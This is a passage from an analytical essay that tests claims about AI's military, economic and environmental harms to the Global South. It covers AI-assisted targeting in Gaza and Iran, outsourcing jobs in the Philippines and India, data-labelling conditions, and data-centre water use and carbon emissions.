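The same arithmetic applies to the claim that AI saves civilians. Better intelligence could reduce the deaths per strike, for example by showing that a family is at home. But if it halved the deaths per strike and tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half. And according to the officers, the army used its software's information about who was at home to strike targets when their families were likely to be with them, which made it easier to kill the families.

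#### The death toll and the genocide finding

Gaza's Health Ministry put the Palestinian death toll at more than 74,000 in late September 2026, according to ABC News' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000* (2026). By 26 November, the toll had reached 74,772 dead and 176,298 wounded, according to Yeni Şafak's *At least 19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Gaza despite ceasefire*. The ministry answers to the Hamas-run government and does not separate civilians from fighters. It also cannot tell which strikes targeted someone Lavender had flagged, so nobody knows how many of these deaths involved AI.

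These deaths averaged about 3,000 a month before the ceasefire of 11 October 2025. Only 1,705 of them came from Israeli attacks after it, or about 126 a month. Israel presumably had much the same software in both periods, so the death rate depended far more on the political decision to fight or stop than on whether the software was available. Lavender may still have made a difference during the fighting.

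In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had killed Palestinians, seriously harmed them, imposed conditions of life meant to destroy them, and taken measures to prevent births. Israel rejected the report as false and distorted. South Africa had brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. In January 2024, the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, but it has yet to decide whether genocide took place.

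Neither the commission's finding nor the court case depends on the use of AI, since the same acts and intent would count just as much if analysts had picked every target by hand. The reports about Lavender could still serve as evidence of what commanders knew, such as the error rate they were willing to accept. But the finding can show only that Israel threatened the survival of Palestinians in Gaza, not that AI did.

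### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), or at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most of the victims were children.

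In the war on Iran, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to Military Times, Maven includes Anthropic's Claude model, which ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one.

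The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database still listed the site as a military facility when the war began.

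The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials described it to Bloomberg. They said that old intelligence, cuts to civilian protection staff and pressure to finalise targets quickly all contributed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

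Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the school. A computer comparison of old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. This is the best recent example of the argument that AI could save civilians, but it is hypothetical. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting doesn't establish that AI chose the school.

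These accounts can both be right. People listed a school in the database as a military site, and others then had less chance to notice the error because the campaign moved fast and people trusted the software too much. Without Maven, the US might still have attacked the site using its old list, perhaps a few days later. AI probably sped up the campaign and contributed to a false sense that a person or a system had checked the target.

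A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. A state can commit that crime without AI, so the finding doesn't show how much the software mattered.

### Drones in Sudan

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office verified at least 2,230 civilian deaths there between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them caused by drones, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. The true toll is probably much higher. In the first half of the year, the office documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 attacks on healthcare facilities. The attacks on markets, looting and restrictions on movement also made it harder for people to get food, a harm that a count of direct deaths doesn't include.

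Drones have become deadlier very quickly. NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* (2026) cites figures from ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflict, showing that drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, including fighters, up 600% from 2024. Drone attacks rose by only 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people as in 2024.

Adding these deaths to the total for military AI would repeat Singh and Vale's mistake, because the figures cover drones of every kind, and people can fly a drone into a market without AI. Reuters lists Sudan among the conflicts where the use of autonomous weapons is causing alarm, but Anews points out that publicly available information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. WGCU reports that even the AI-assisted weapons used in Gaza and Ukraine were under remote human control.

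Drones may also have replaced other weapons. The UN office says tactics in Sudan have changed, particularly through the use of drones, but that the toll on civilians "has remained as consistent as ever". If the two sides would otherwise have used more artillery, drones have caused fewer extra deaths than the raw count. But drones have increasingly hit places far from the front line, which artillery might not have reached.

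### Would a treaty help?

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, talks in Geneva ended with a promise to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left the question open (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Any of the 128 member states can block a treaty.

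A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human would probably not cover Lavender or Maven, because an officer approves each strike. The ban would matter if such weapons spread, but the strongest evidence linking deaths to AI concerns software that would remain legal.

### Applying the five tests

The records of deaths are fairly good, while the records of what AI did are poor.

| Case | Deaths | What we know about AI's role |
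|---|---|---|
| Libya, Kargu-2 attacks, 2020 | No count | An autonomous attack is possible but unconfirmed |
| Gaza, October 2023 to November 2026 | 74,772 | Unnamed officers say that software proposed targets, and Israel disputes this |
| Minab school, February 2026 | More than 150 | Software helped to plan the campaign, and its part in the error is disputed |
| Sudan, drone strikes, January to October 2026 | More than 1,630 civilians | Not established |

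Severity is the easiest test to meet, since a harm that kills people is crushing by any standard. But the harm is much too narrow to be existential for humanity. If AI had caused every death in Gaza and all of the 59,000 or more deaths that ACLED attributes to the first three years of Sudan's war, the total would be about 134,000 people, or one in every 62,000 alive today. That would be little more than 1% of the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure for a global catastrophe.

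The scope test can give a different result when applied to a particular people. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza before the war, so the ministry's toll is roughly one in thirty residents. Most of the population is alive, and whether the harm is existential for them depends on whether they can stay, rebuild and keep a shared life going. The commission's genocide finding is a serious reason to think their survival as a people is in danger, but it doesn't prove that the damage is permanent. Deaths fell after the ceasefire, which shows that at least the killing can slow down.

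The military case is weakest on attribution. In Libya and Sudan, nobody has shown that AI killed anyone who would otherwise have lived. In Gaza, software may well have added thousands of deaths, because a long list of targets leads to more deaths when the rules for each strike are loose. But that claim rests on anonymous testimony and a guess about what the army would have done without the software. Singh and Vale wrote before most of this evidence existed. Their worry about military AI in the South looks better founded now than in 2021, though the strongest support for it comes from software their essay doesn't mention.

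Armies could settle much of this by publishing how many targets their software proposed, how many their officers rejected, and how long the officers spent reviewing each one.

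## How much economic harm has AI done in the Global South?

Singh and Vale's economic forecast is easier to check than their military claims because they named an industry and a country. They expected companies in the North to stop sending work overseas as AI and robots became cheaper, and gave the example of chatbots replacing call-centre workers in the Philippines. They thought this would "likely leave large portions of local populations without a source of income" and so threaten their survival. But by 2025, Philippine outsourcing companies employed about 30% more people than in 2021.

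The forecast has been wrong so far, but AI may still have done economic harm. The industry might have grown faster without chatbots. AI could also stop poorer countries from growing by selling cheap labour to richer ones, as many have done. The AI industry itself also pays some people in the South very little to label data or screen violent material.

### How a chatbot affects a call centre

Suppose an American bank pays a company in Manila to answer its customers' questions because wages are lower there. The bank then installs a chatbot, which handles the simple questions and passes the rest to Manila. The staff in Manila also get software that suggests answers, so each person handles more questions an hour. The bank now needs fewer people to serve the same number of customers. But each answer is cheaper, so the bank may offer more support, and other companies may start to outsource theirs.

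The number of jobs depends on all of these changes:

jobs = amount of work × share left to people ÷ work per person

*AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times, cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If a chatbot took over a quarter of the work at a company with 1,000 staff, and the remaining staff became 15% more productive, the company would need only 652 people (1,000 × 0.75 ÷ 1.15). To keep all 1,000, it would need about 53% more work. An industry can therefore keep hiring while AI removes about a third of the jobs per customer, if demand grows fast enough.

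### What happened in the Philippines

The best series of job figures is in *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the trade association for Philippine outsourcing. The figures cover everyone from call-centre staff to animators.

| Year | Jobs (millions) | Growth in jobs | Revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.45 | 10% | 29.5 |
| 2022 | 1.57 | 8% | 32.5 |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 8% | 35.5 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 7% | 38.0 |
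| 2025 | 1.89 | 4% | 40.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 3% | 42.3 |

Singh and Vale cited a news report that companies' use of bots had risen from less than 10% of the time before the pandemic to almost 25%, and could reach 35% by the end of 2021. Whether or not it did, the industry added about 120,000 jobs the following year. Contact centres, where chatbots are the most obvious threat, grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*, even though generative AI had become the sector's most widely adopted new technology.

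These figures come from the industry, which has an interest in looking healthy. The Philippine Statistics Authority (2023), a government agency, counted 849,058 outsourcing workers in 2021, about 600,000 fewer than IBPAP. But the agency's count rose by 10.8% that year, close to IBPAP's 10%, so the two sources differ more on the industry's size than on its growth.

The table also shows a sharp slowdown. If the industry had grown as fast in 2025 as it did in 2024, it would have had about 60,000 more jobs by the end of the year. AI may explain some of that gap, but as Punongbayan points out, industry totals can't isolate its effect. American politicians are also trying to discourage offshoring, for example with the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and clients may be holding back in case it passes.

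IBPAP has also lowered its expectations, from a target of 2.5 million jobs by 2028 to a forecast of between 1.85 and 2.14 million (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Punongbayan calculates that the old target required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025, a rate the industry has reached only once since 2016, so the difference shouldn't be counted as jobs lost to AI. Still, the bottom of the new range is below 2025 employment, so even the trade association thinks the industry might shrink.

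A complete collapse of the Philippine IT-BPM industry would be a national disaster, but nothing close to that has happened. If each of the industry's 1.89 million workers supports four other people, about 9.5 million people, or roughly 8% of Filipinos, depend on these jobs. The industry also produces more than 8% of the country's output, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*.

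### What happened in India

India's technology industry is about three times as large, and its workforce has also grown. Nasscom (2022), the industry's trade association, reported a record 445,000 net hires as the workforce passed 5 million. The workforce had reached 5.95 million by the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to *FY26 tech revenue to grow 6.1% to hit $315 bn* in Financial Express.

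Some of this growth came from a change in counting, not from hiring. Nasscom first reported a total of 5.43 million workers for the year to March 2024 (The Hans India, *Tech industry in India hits $254 bn in revenue in FY24*). It later added 240,000, raising the total to 5.67 million, after a new study of the offices that multinationals run in India (Nasscom, *The Tech Industry in India likely to reach milestone $300Bn Revenue*, 2025).

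Hiring is also far below its peak. The industry added only 60,000 people in the year to March 2024 and 135,000 in the year to March 2026. Hiring was lowest when most companies had barely begun to use generative AI, which suggests that the end of the pandemic boom caused more of the initial fall than AI did.

AI may be doing more harm to jobs now. The workforce of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, shrank by 23,460 people in the year to March 2026. Most of the reduction came from layoffs under a plan to adapt to AI, according to Business Standard's *Top 5 IT cos' net hiring down for FY26; uncertainties to continue*, though clients were also spending less because of wars and a weak economy. The five largest Indian IT companies then added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but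 demand remains weak*.

Analysts disagree about whether revenue growth still leads to hiring. Aditya Jhaver of Crisil, a ratings agency, says AI has broken the link because clients now ask for the same results with fewer people (Sangeetha G, 2026, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*). He doesn't expect mass recruitment to return even if revenue grows by more than 10% a year. Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsight, a research company, told Business Standard that headcount at the top five companies still rises roughly in line with revenue. Across the industry, revenue grew by 6.1% in the last financial year and headcount by 2.3%, which fits Jhaver's view better, although one year is not much evidence.

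The total number of jobs can also grow while some people lose theirs and can't get another. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies are laying off workers with five to twelve years' experience faster than they replace them, in jobs such as manual testing and routine technical support. Hiring in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity is growing by about 16% a year, but a former software tester may not have the skills for those jobs. AI has plausibly done serious harm to someone in that position.

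### Exposure is not job loss

Estimates of how many jobs are "exposed" to AI are about the future, and people often misread them. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* defines exposure as the extent to which somebody could do a job using AI, so AI could either replace or help an exposed worker. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) separates these cases using "complementarity", which is high if AI would mostly assist the worker and low if it might do the work instead. For example, a surgeon who uses AI to read scans still has to operate, but AI might do all of a data-entry clerk's work.

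The table combines the IMF's overall estimates reported by MyJoyOnline, the IMF's (2024) breakdown by complementarity, and newer figures from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

| Share of jobs | Richer economies | Poorer economies |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI (IMF) | 60% | 40% in emerging markets, 26% in low-income countries |
| Exposed, high complementarity (IMF) | 27% | 16% in emerging markets |
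| Exposed, low complementarity (IMF) | 33% | 24% in emerging markets |
| At risk of automation by generative AI (World Bank) | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Could become meaningfully more productive (World Bank) | 18.7% | 16.2% |

The IMF's figure for low-complementarity jobs in emerging markets is more than five times the World Bank's figure for jobs at risk in poorer countries. The two groups of countries differ, but the main reason is probably that the World Bank's measure is narrower. The "40% of jobs" figure is not a forecast of unemployment. For jobs to be lost, a company has to adopt the software, find that it works in the local language, and spend less on it than on wages. Demand also has to stay low enough that the company doesn't do more work with the same staff instead.

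On both measures, a smaller share of jobs is at risk in poorer countries, mostly because computer work is less common there. But those countries have about 80% of the world's workers. On the World Bank's figures, at-risk jobs in poorer countries make up about 3.6% of all jobs worldwide (0.8 × 4.5%), and those in richer countries make up about 2.8% (0.2 × 14.2%). So more than half of the jobs at risk are in the South, around 130 million if about 3.6 billion people have jobs worldwide.

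In poor countries, AI may also take jobs before it makes other workers more productive. A study by the World Bank and the ILO, the UN's labour agency, covered 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's jobs. It found that people whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, even in poor countries, so companies could replace them quickly. Many of the people who could use AI to become more productive lack a reliable connection. The study calls this problem "small buffer, big bottlenecks", as quoted in Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*. The vulnerable jobs are often clerical ones, which have long been a way into decent work for women and young people.

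There is some evidence of actual losses. The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, a particular problem for young people. But this is a correlation, and a June 2026 ILO review cited by Punongbayan concluded that large-scale displacement is still limited.

### The export route to growth

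South Korea, Taiwan and China all became much richer partly by selling goods to wealthier countries. In outline, the process works like this:

1. A poor country has cheap labour, so foreign companies order simple goods such as clothes from it.
2. People leave small farms for factories, where they produce and earn more.
3. Exports bring in foreign currency, which pays for machinery, fuel and medicine.
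4. Local companies learn from the work and move on to harder products.
5. Wages rise, and the simplest work moves to a poorer country, which can begin the same process.

Automation could stop this at the first step. If a machine in Ohio could sew a shirt for less than it costs to pay a worker in Dhaka and ship the shirt, cheap labour would no longer attract orders. The countries that hadn't yet started would suffer most. Their factories would never open, so nobody would lose a job and employment statistics wouldn't show the harm.

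Moving offshored manufacturing back has so far been harder than Singh and Vale expected when they wrote about the collapse of offshoring. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. This is only one company's experience, and robots have improved since then.

India took a different route by exporting services. *India's Technology Services* (2026), by the government think tank NITI Aayog, puts the industry's revenue at about $265 billion a year, or nearly 7% of the country's output. It says AI is shrinking the market for traditional services while creating new ones. It warns of a shortfall of $250–300 billion by 2035, but that is relative to a very ambitious target, and under its projection revenue would still roughly double, to between $500 billion and $580 billion.

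If Jhaver is right, though, that revenue could come with few new jobs. Exports spread prosperity mainly by employing people, so an industry that doubles its sales without hiring may enrich its owners and pay more tax, but it won't move many people out of badly paid work. India already shows some signs of this pattern, though hiring there has not stopped.

### Data labelling and content moderation

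AI models learn partly from examples that people have labelled. Workers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, type out recordings, and watch and label violent videos so that a filter can learn to block them. AI companies often pay contractors to organise this work, and the contractors hire people where wages are low, without stable contracts. If the workers ask for better terms, the AI company can switch to another contractor.

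Millions of people in countries like Kenya, India and the Philippines do this work, and pay can be as low as $1.50 an hour, or $12 for an eight-hour day, according to a 2025 commentary in E-International Relations. The commentary gives no sample size for the pay figure, so the figure doesn't show what a typical worker earns.

The commentary also describes psychological trauma among Kenyan content moderators, who spend hours looking at disturbing material with little or no mental health support. The best-known medical evidence comes from a lawsuit in Nairobi, for which a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of 185 former Facebook moderators. People who sue their employer are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of all moderators are ill, but more than 140 cases would be appalling at any workplace.

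These moderators were screening posts on a social network, and the posts would have needed screening even without AI. Automatic filters may reduce the number of horrible images people have to see, once somebody has labelled enough of them to train the filters. Most data labelling, by contrast, exists only to build AI.

AI is not to blame for all of a labeller's poverty. Without AI, the labeller would not have had this job, and may have taken it because the alternatives were worse. Suppose a woman in Nairobi could earn $1 an hour selling vegetables, and takes a labelling job at $1.50. AI has raised her pay by 50 cents an hour. The AI company may still be exploiting her if it could easily afford to pay her $4. And if the job leaves her with nightmares for ten years, she may be worse off overall despite the higher pay.

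This kind of exploitation supports Singh and Vale's claim about moral significance better than their claim about magnitude. Paying someone $1.50 an hour can be unjust even if she gains from the deal, but the injustice doesn't make the harm to her as large as a loss of life.

### The danger of being left out

Many governments in the South worry less about AI taking jobs than about having too little access to AI. At a meeting in New Delhi in September 2026, the BRICS countries, a group of eleven that includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, declared that AI presents "immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth", according to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*. They called for international cooperation to make AI more accessible as well as safe, especially for the Global South. Xi Jinping offered training courses, help with smart factories and an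 open-source AI community. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, supported outside checks on AI companies but said countries should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly.

The World Bank is even more hopeful. It thinks AI could compress a century of development into ten years if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, which are among the hardest things for a poor country to improve quickly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* reports that the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline". According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, countries don't need to build giant models, but they do need to adapt AI tools to local languages and institutions.

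The Bank estimates that poorer countries have 3.6 jobs that AI could make more productive for every job at risk of automation, compared with 1.3 in richer countries. So the South has more to gain relative to what it could lose. The ILO's finding about internet access is the main reason to doubt that the South will get those gains soon.

The BRICS declaration is a problem for Singh and Vale's complaint that people in the North decide which AI risks matter, because leaders from the South asked for more AI when they set out their own priorities. But governments don't always represent the people AI harms. A president may welcome an AI boom that raises exports even if thousands of clerks lose their jobs. China also has its own reasons to promote open access, since its companies make many of the models other countries would use.

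If lack of access to AI is a harm, it differs from the one in Singh and Vale's essay because it would come from having too little AI, and the remedy would be to spread the technology faster. Both harms could occur in the same country. In the Philippines, a call-centre worker might lose her job to a chatbot while a rural nurse lacks an internet connection good enough to use one.

### When does lost income cost lives?

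Singh and Vale's argument works only if unemployment threatens people's survival, which it can do in several ways. A family that loses its main wage may use up its savings, then cut back on food and medicine and take children out of school. Relatives who relied on that wage also have less money. If enough people lose their jobs at once, the government collects less tax just as more people need help.

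How much a job loss harms a household depends largely on the safety net. A hypothetical household of five lives on $10 a day and spends $6 of it on food. If the mother loses her call-centre job and can earn only $4 a day as a street seller, the family is $2 a day short for food. A benefit of $3 a day would cover the food and leave $1 for medicine. Paying this benefit to 60,000 households for a year would cost about $66 million, or 0.16% of the Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue in 2025.

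A country with a sizeable export industry could therefore often prevent the worst outcomes for far less than the workers have lost. But it needs a way to find and pay these people, and in low-income countries only about one person in ten receives any social protection benefit. Singh and Vale were right that weak institutions would make the same shock more dangerous in the South. So AI would be only one cause of any deaths, and whoever failed to build the safety net would also be responsible.

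If AI slowed growth across many countries, the resulting deaths could eventually far outnumber those among laid-off clerks. As countries become richer, they can afford clean water, vaccines and hospitals, and fewer children die. However, no particular child's death could be traced to AI.

### Can countries recover?

Present economic harm from AI is nowhere near existential for humanity. If all 130 million at-risk jobs in poorer countries disappeared, and each had supported four people including the worker, about 520 million people would be affected, or 6% of humanity. Even if they lost all their welfare for good, the loss would be far below the 50% required by the lower of Greaves's suggested thresholds. The harm also doesn't threaten the survival of a particular people, since call-centre workers and data labellers belong to many different peoples.

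The harms vary in severity. A laid-off software tester may find other work within months, while trauma can last for decades. The evidence is fairly good on the number of jobs, but poor on how many of them AI has destroyed and on the typical pay and health of data workers.

Whether AI slows a country's growth temporarily or shuts it out of growth permanently matters most. Suppose a country with an income of $2,000 per person would have grown by 5% a year without AI. After 30 years, its income would have been about $8,600 per person, but if AI cuts growth to 3%, it would be only about $4,900. That is a terrible loss, and many people would die who would otherwise have lived. If growth then returns to 5%, the country reaches $8,600 about 12 years late, but if growth never recovers, the delay keeps getting longer.

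The evidence so far suggests slower growth at worst. Outsourcing companies in India and the Philippines are still growing, and some are moving into more specialised work. Countries have also lost export industries before and found others, because there was always something else their low-wage workers could make or do more cheaply than anyone else.

In the past, poor countries have recovered by accepting lower wages and starting again with simple exports. AI could make that impossible if machines could eventually do nearly all work for less than the lowest wage a person can live on. A poor country would then have no cheap labour to sell in any industry, and would depend on its natural resources, any machines it owned, or the generosity of richer countries. Today's chatbots can't do that much work so cheaply, and machines that could would also threaten workers in the North.

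## How much environmental harm has AI done in the Global South?

Singh and Vale suggest that environmental damage may be the most notable of AI's harms to the South. It could also last the longest, since lead can stay in soil for generations and much of the carbon dioxide from a power station remains in the atmosphere for centuries. Singh and Vale describe a supply chain that starts with mines and ends with electronic waste, both in the South, and does the most damage where environmental agencies are underfunded and rules are lax. But they don't give volumes for any stage of the chain or estimate AI's share of the damage.

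AI's share of environmental harm in the Global South is hard to estimate because the same mines, power stations and scrapyards also serve phones, cars and ordinary websites. Researchers have made reasonable estimates of AI's carbon emissions and rough projections of its electronic waste. AI's share of mining and most local water use is unknown.

### Mining

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the raw materials of AI hardware include cobalt, lithium, tantalum and rare earths, and that extracting them destroys habitats, pollutes water and emits carbon. The commentary in E-International Relations adds nickel to this list of materials. According to the commentary, the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt, in hazardous conditions and often with child labour, and similar mines in the Philippines and Latin America have polluted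 water, cleared forests and forced Indigenous communities off their land.

These are serious harms, but computing is not the main use of most of these minerals:

| Mineral | Largest use | Use in AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Rechargeable batteries | Backup batteries, and traces in chips |
| Lithium | Rechargeable batteries | Backup batteries |
| Nickel | Stainless steel | Some batteries and metal parts |
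| Rare earths | Magnets for motors and turbines | Hard drives and fans |
| Copper | Wiring, buildings and power grids | Cables, circuit boards and cooling |
| Tantalum | Electronic components | Capacitors on circuit boards |
| Tin | Solder | Solder on circuit boards |

Data centres need batteries, both for power cuts and to smooth the sudden swings in the power that AI servers draw. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates that data centres could have 20–25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. That would add to demand for lithium, but much less to demand for cobalt and nickel, because most large storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate, which contains neither. Congolese cobalt, which AI's critics often cite, is therefore one of their weaker examples.

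Tantalum is a better example. Manufacturers use it in capacitors, the small components that steady the voltage on a circuit board, and much of the ore comes from central Africa. The mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo produce about 15% of the world's supply, and the M23 rebel group, which seized them in 2024, taxes the trade. People who buy AI servers, phones or cars may therefore help to fund a war. It is very hard to work out how much of the tantalum goes to AI, because smelters mix ore from many mines and sell to companies that supply every kind of electronics.

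AI's share of new mining could be much larger than its share of all mining. Suppose the world's use of a metal rises from 100 tonnes to 104 tonnes a year, and AI's use rises from 1 tonne to 3 tonnes. AI uses only about 3% of the metal, but it accounts for half of the increase. If a company opens a mine to meet the extra demand, AI may be a large part of the reason.

### Data centres and water

Most of the data centres that run AI are in the North. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled public records on 9,946 data centres and picked out those that seemed suited to AI, using clues such as liquid cooling and very dense server racks. The United States had 67% of the AI capacity they found in 2024, and its share will rise to 73% by 2030 if companies carry out their published plans. China would come next in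 2030 with about 5%, followed by the United Kingdom with 3%.

E-International Relations says that new data centres often go to the South, and names South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil as hubs. That may be true of data centres in general but doesn't seem true of AI capacity, though the inventory might miss some sites in countries where public records are poor. AI's electricity use could still grow very fast in a few Southern countries. Xie and colleagues expect it to rise 9.7-fold in India and 8.1-fold in Malaysia between 2024 and 2030.

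Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water on site, and the power stations that supply them consume water too. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates that AI's total water consumption for 2025 could be between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres. Electricity generation accounts for about nine-tenths of this. The upper figure is more than people drink in bottled water each year, but only about 0.02% of the fresh water that the world withdraws from rivers, lakes and aquifers.

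Water use that is a small percentage of the global total can still be a serious problem for people whose aquifer is running dry. The two best-known disputes over data centers' water use in the Global South both involve Google.

In 2023, during Uruguay's worst drought in over 70 years, the capital, Montevideo, almost ran out of drinking water, and the state water company mixed salty water into the supply. Google was planning a data centre in the neighbouring department of Canelones. According to environment ministry figures that a researcher obtained through a lawsuit, the data centre would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. Google later switched to a design that cools the servers with air.

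In Chile, Google had approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could draw up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. If people in Chile use as much water at home as in the Uruguayan comparison, that would supply about 106,000 people, more than the population of Cerrillos. In February 2024, an environmental court partly revoked the permit and told Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Later that year, Google said it would start the project again with air cooling.

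Google dropped both plans before drawing the water, so the disputes are evidence of harm that companies were willing to risk, but not of harm that AI has done. They also count somewhat against Singh and Vale's point about weak regulation, since residents, researchers and a court changed the plans of one of the world's richest companies. But Chile and Uruguay are among the wealthier countries in the South, and their courts are fairly strong. People in a poorer country might not have found out how much water the company wanted.

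It is also unclear how much of the water would have been for AI. Google announced both projects before ChatGPT came out, and its data centres also run search, email and video. None of the 11 technology companies that de Vries-Gao examined reports AI's electricity or water use separately. In a study of its Gemini model, Google left out the water that power stations consume, saying it "does not fully control" that water. That is a poor reason, since the power stations consume the water to supply Google with electricity.

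### Carbon emissions

Air cooling saves water on site, but it usually takes more electricity, so some of the harm moves to the power station. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever people emit it, so emissions from powering a data centre in Texas can harm people in the Global South as much as emissions from powering one in Mumbai.

The world's data centres account for about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. Allianz Trade's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026) puts AI at 15–20% of data centres' electricity use. If AI's share of their emissions is the same, it accounts for 27–36 million tonnes a year.

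Two other estimates use different data. Xie and colleagues added up the emissions of individual sites and got 20.4 million tonnes for 2024. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres then grew by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA. If emissions grew at the same rate, the 2025 figure would be about 31 million tonnes. De Vries-Gao used estimates of AI chip production and got between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes for 2025.

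De Vries-Gao's range is wide mostly because AI was growing so quickly. The lower figure is based on AI systems drawing 9.4 gigawatts throughout 2025, their estimated demand at the end of 2024. The upper figure is based on them drawing 23 gigawatts all year, a level they could only have reached by the end of it. Average demand for the year was presumably in between, so 79.7 million tonnes is probably too high. However, none of these estimates includes the emissions from building the data centres and making the chips.

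#### How many people will these emissions kill?

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, provides a way to convert emissions into deaths. He estimated how many more people would die by 2100 because of higher temperatures if someone emitted one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. The calculation has three steps:

1. A climate model estimates how much the extra tonne would raise the temperature in each later year.
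2. Studies of heat and cold show how much that would raise the death rate.
3. Adding up the extra deaths from 2020 to 2100 gives the number of deaths per tonne.

Each additional degree of warming kills more people than the one before, so the death toll from a given amount of carbon dioxide depends on how hot the world gets. Bressler expects one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, and one for every 9,318 tonnes if governments cut emissions quickly and limit warming to 2.4°C.

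To estimate the deaths from one year of AI, we can divide its emissions by these figures:

deaths = tonnes of carbon dioxide ÷ tonnes per death

| AI's emissions in 2025 | Deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C | Deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 2.4°C |
|---|---|---|
| 32.6 million tonnes | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| 79.7 million tonnes | 18,000 | 8,600 |

On these assumptions, AI's emissions in 2025 will kill between about 3,500 and 18,000 people this century. Current policies would probably lead to a little under 3°C of warming, so the right-hand column is likely to be more accurate. The table applies Bressler's figures for 2020 to emissions from 2025, which should make only a small difference.

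The uncertainty is much larger than the table suggests, because the table uses only Bressler's central estimates. His high estimate for the 4.1°C world is three times his central one, and would raise the largest figure in the table to about 54,000 deaths. Under his low estimate, the same emissions would prevent about 14,000 deaths, because a warmer world also has fewer deaths from cold. Bressler counts only deaths from temperature. He leaves out deaths from floods, hunger, infectious disease and war, and thinks this probably makes his central estimate too low.

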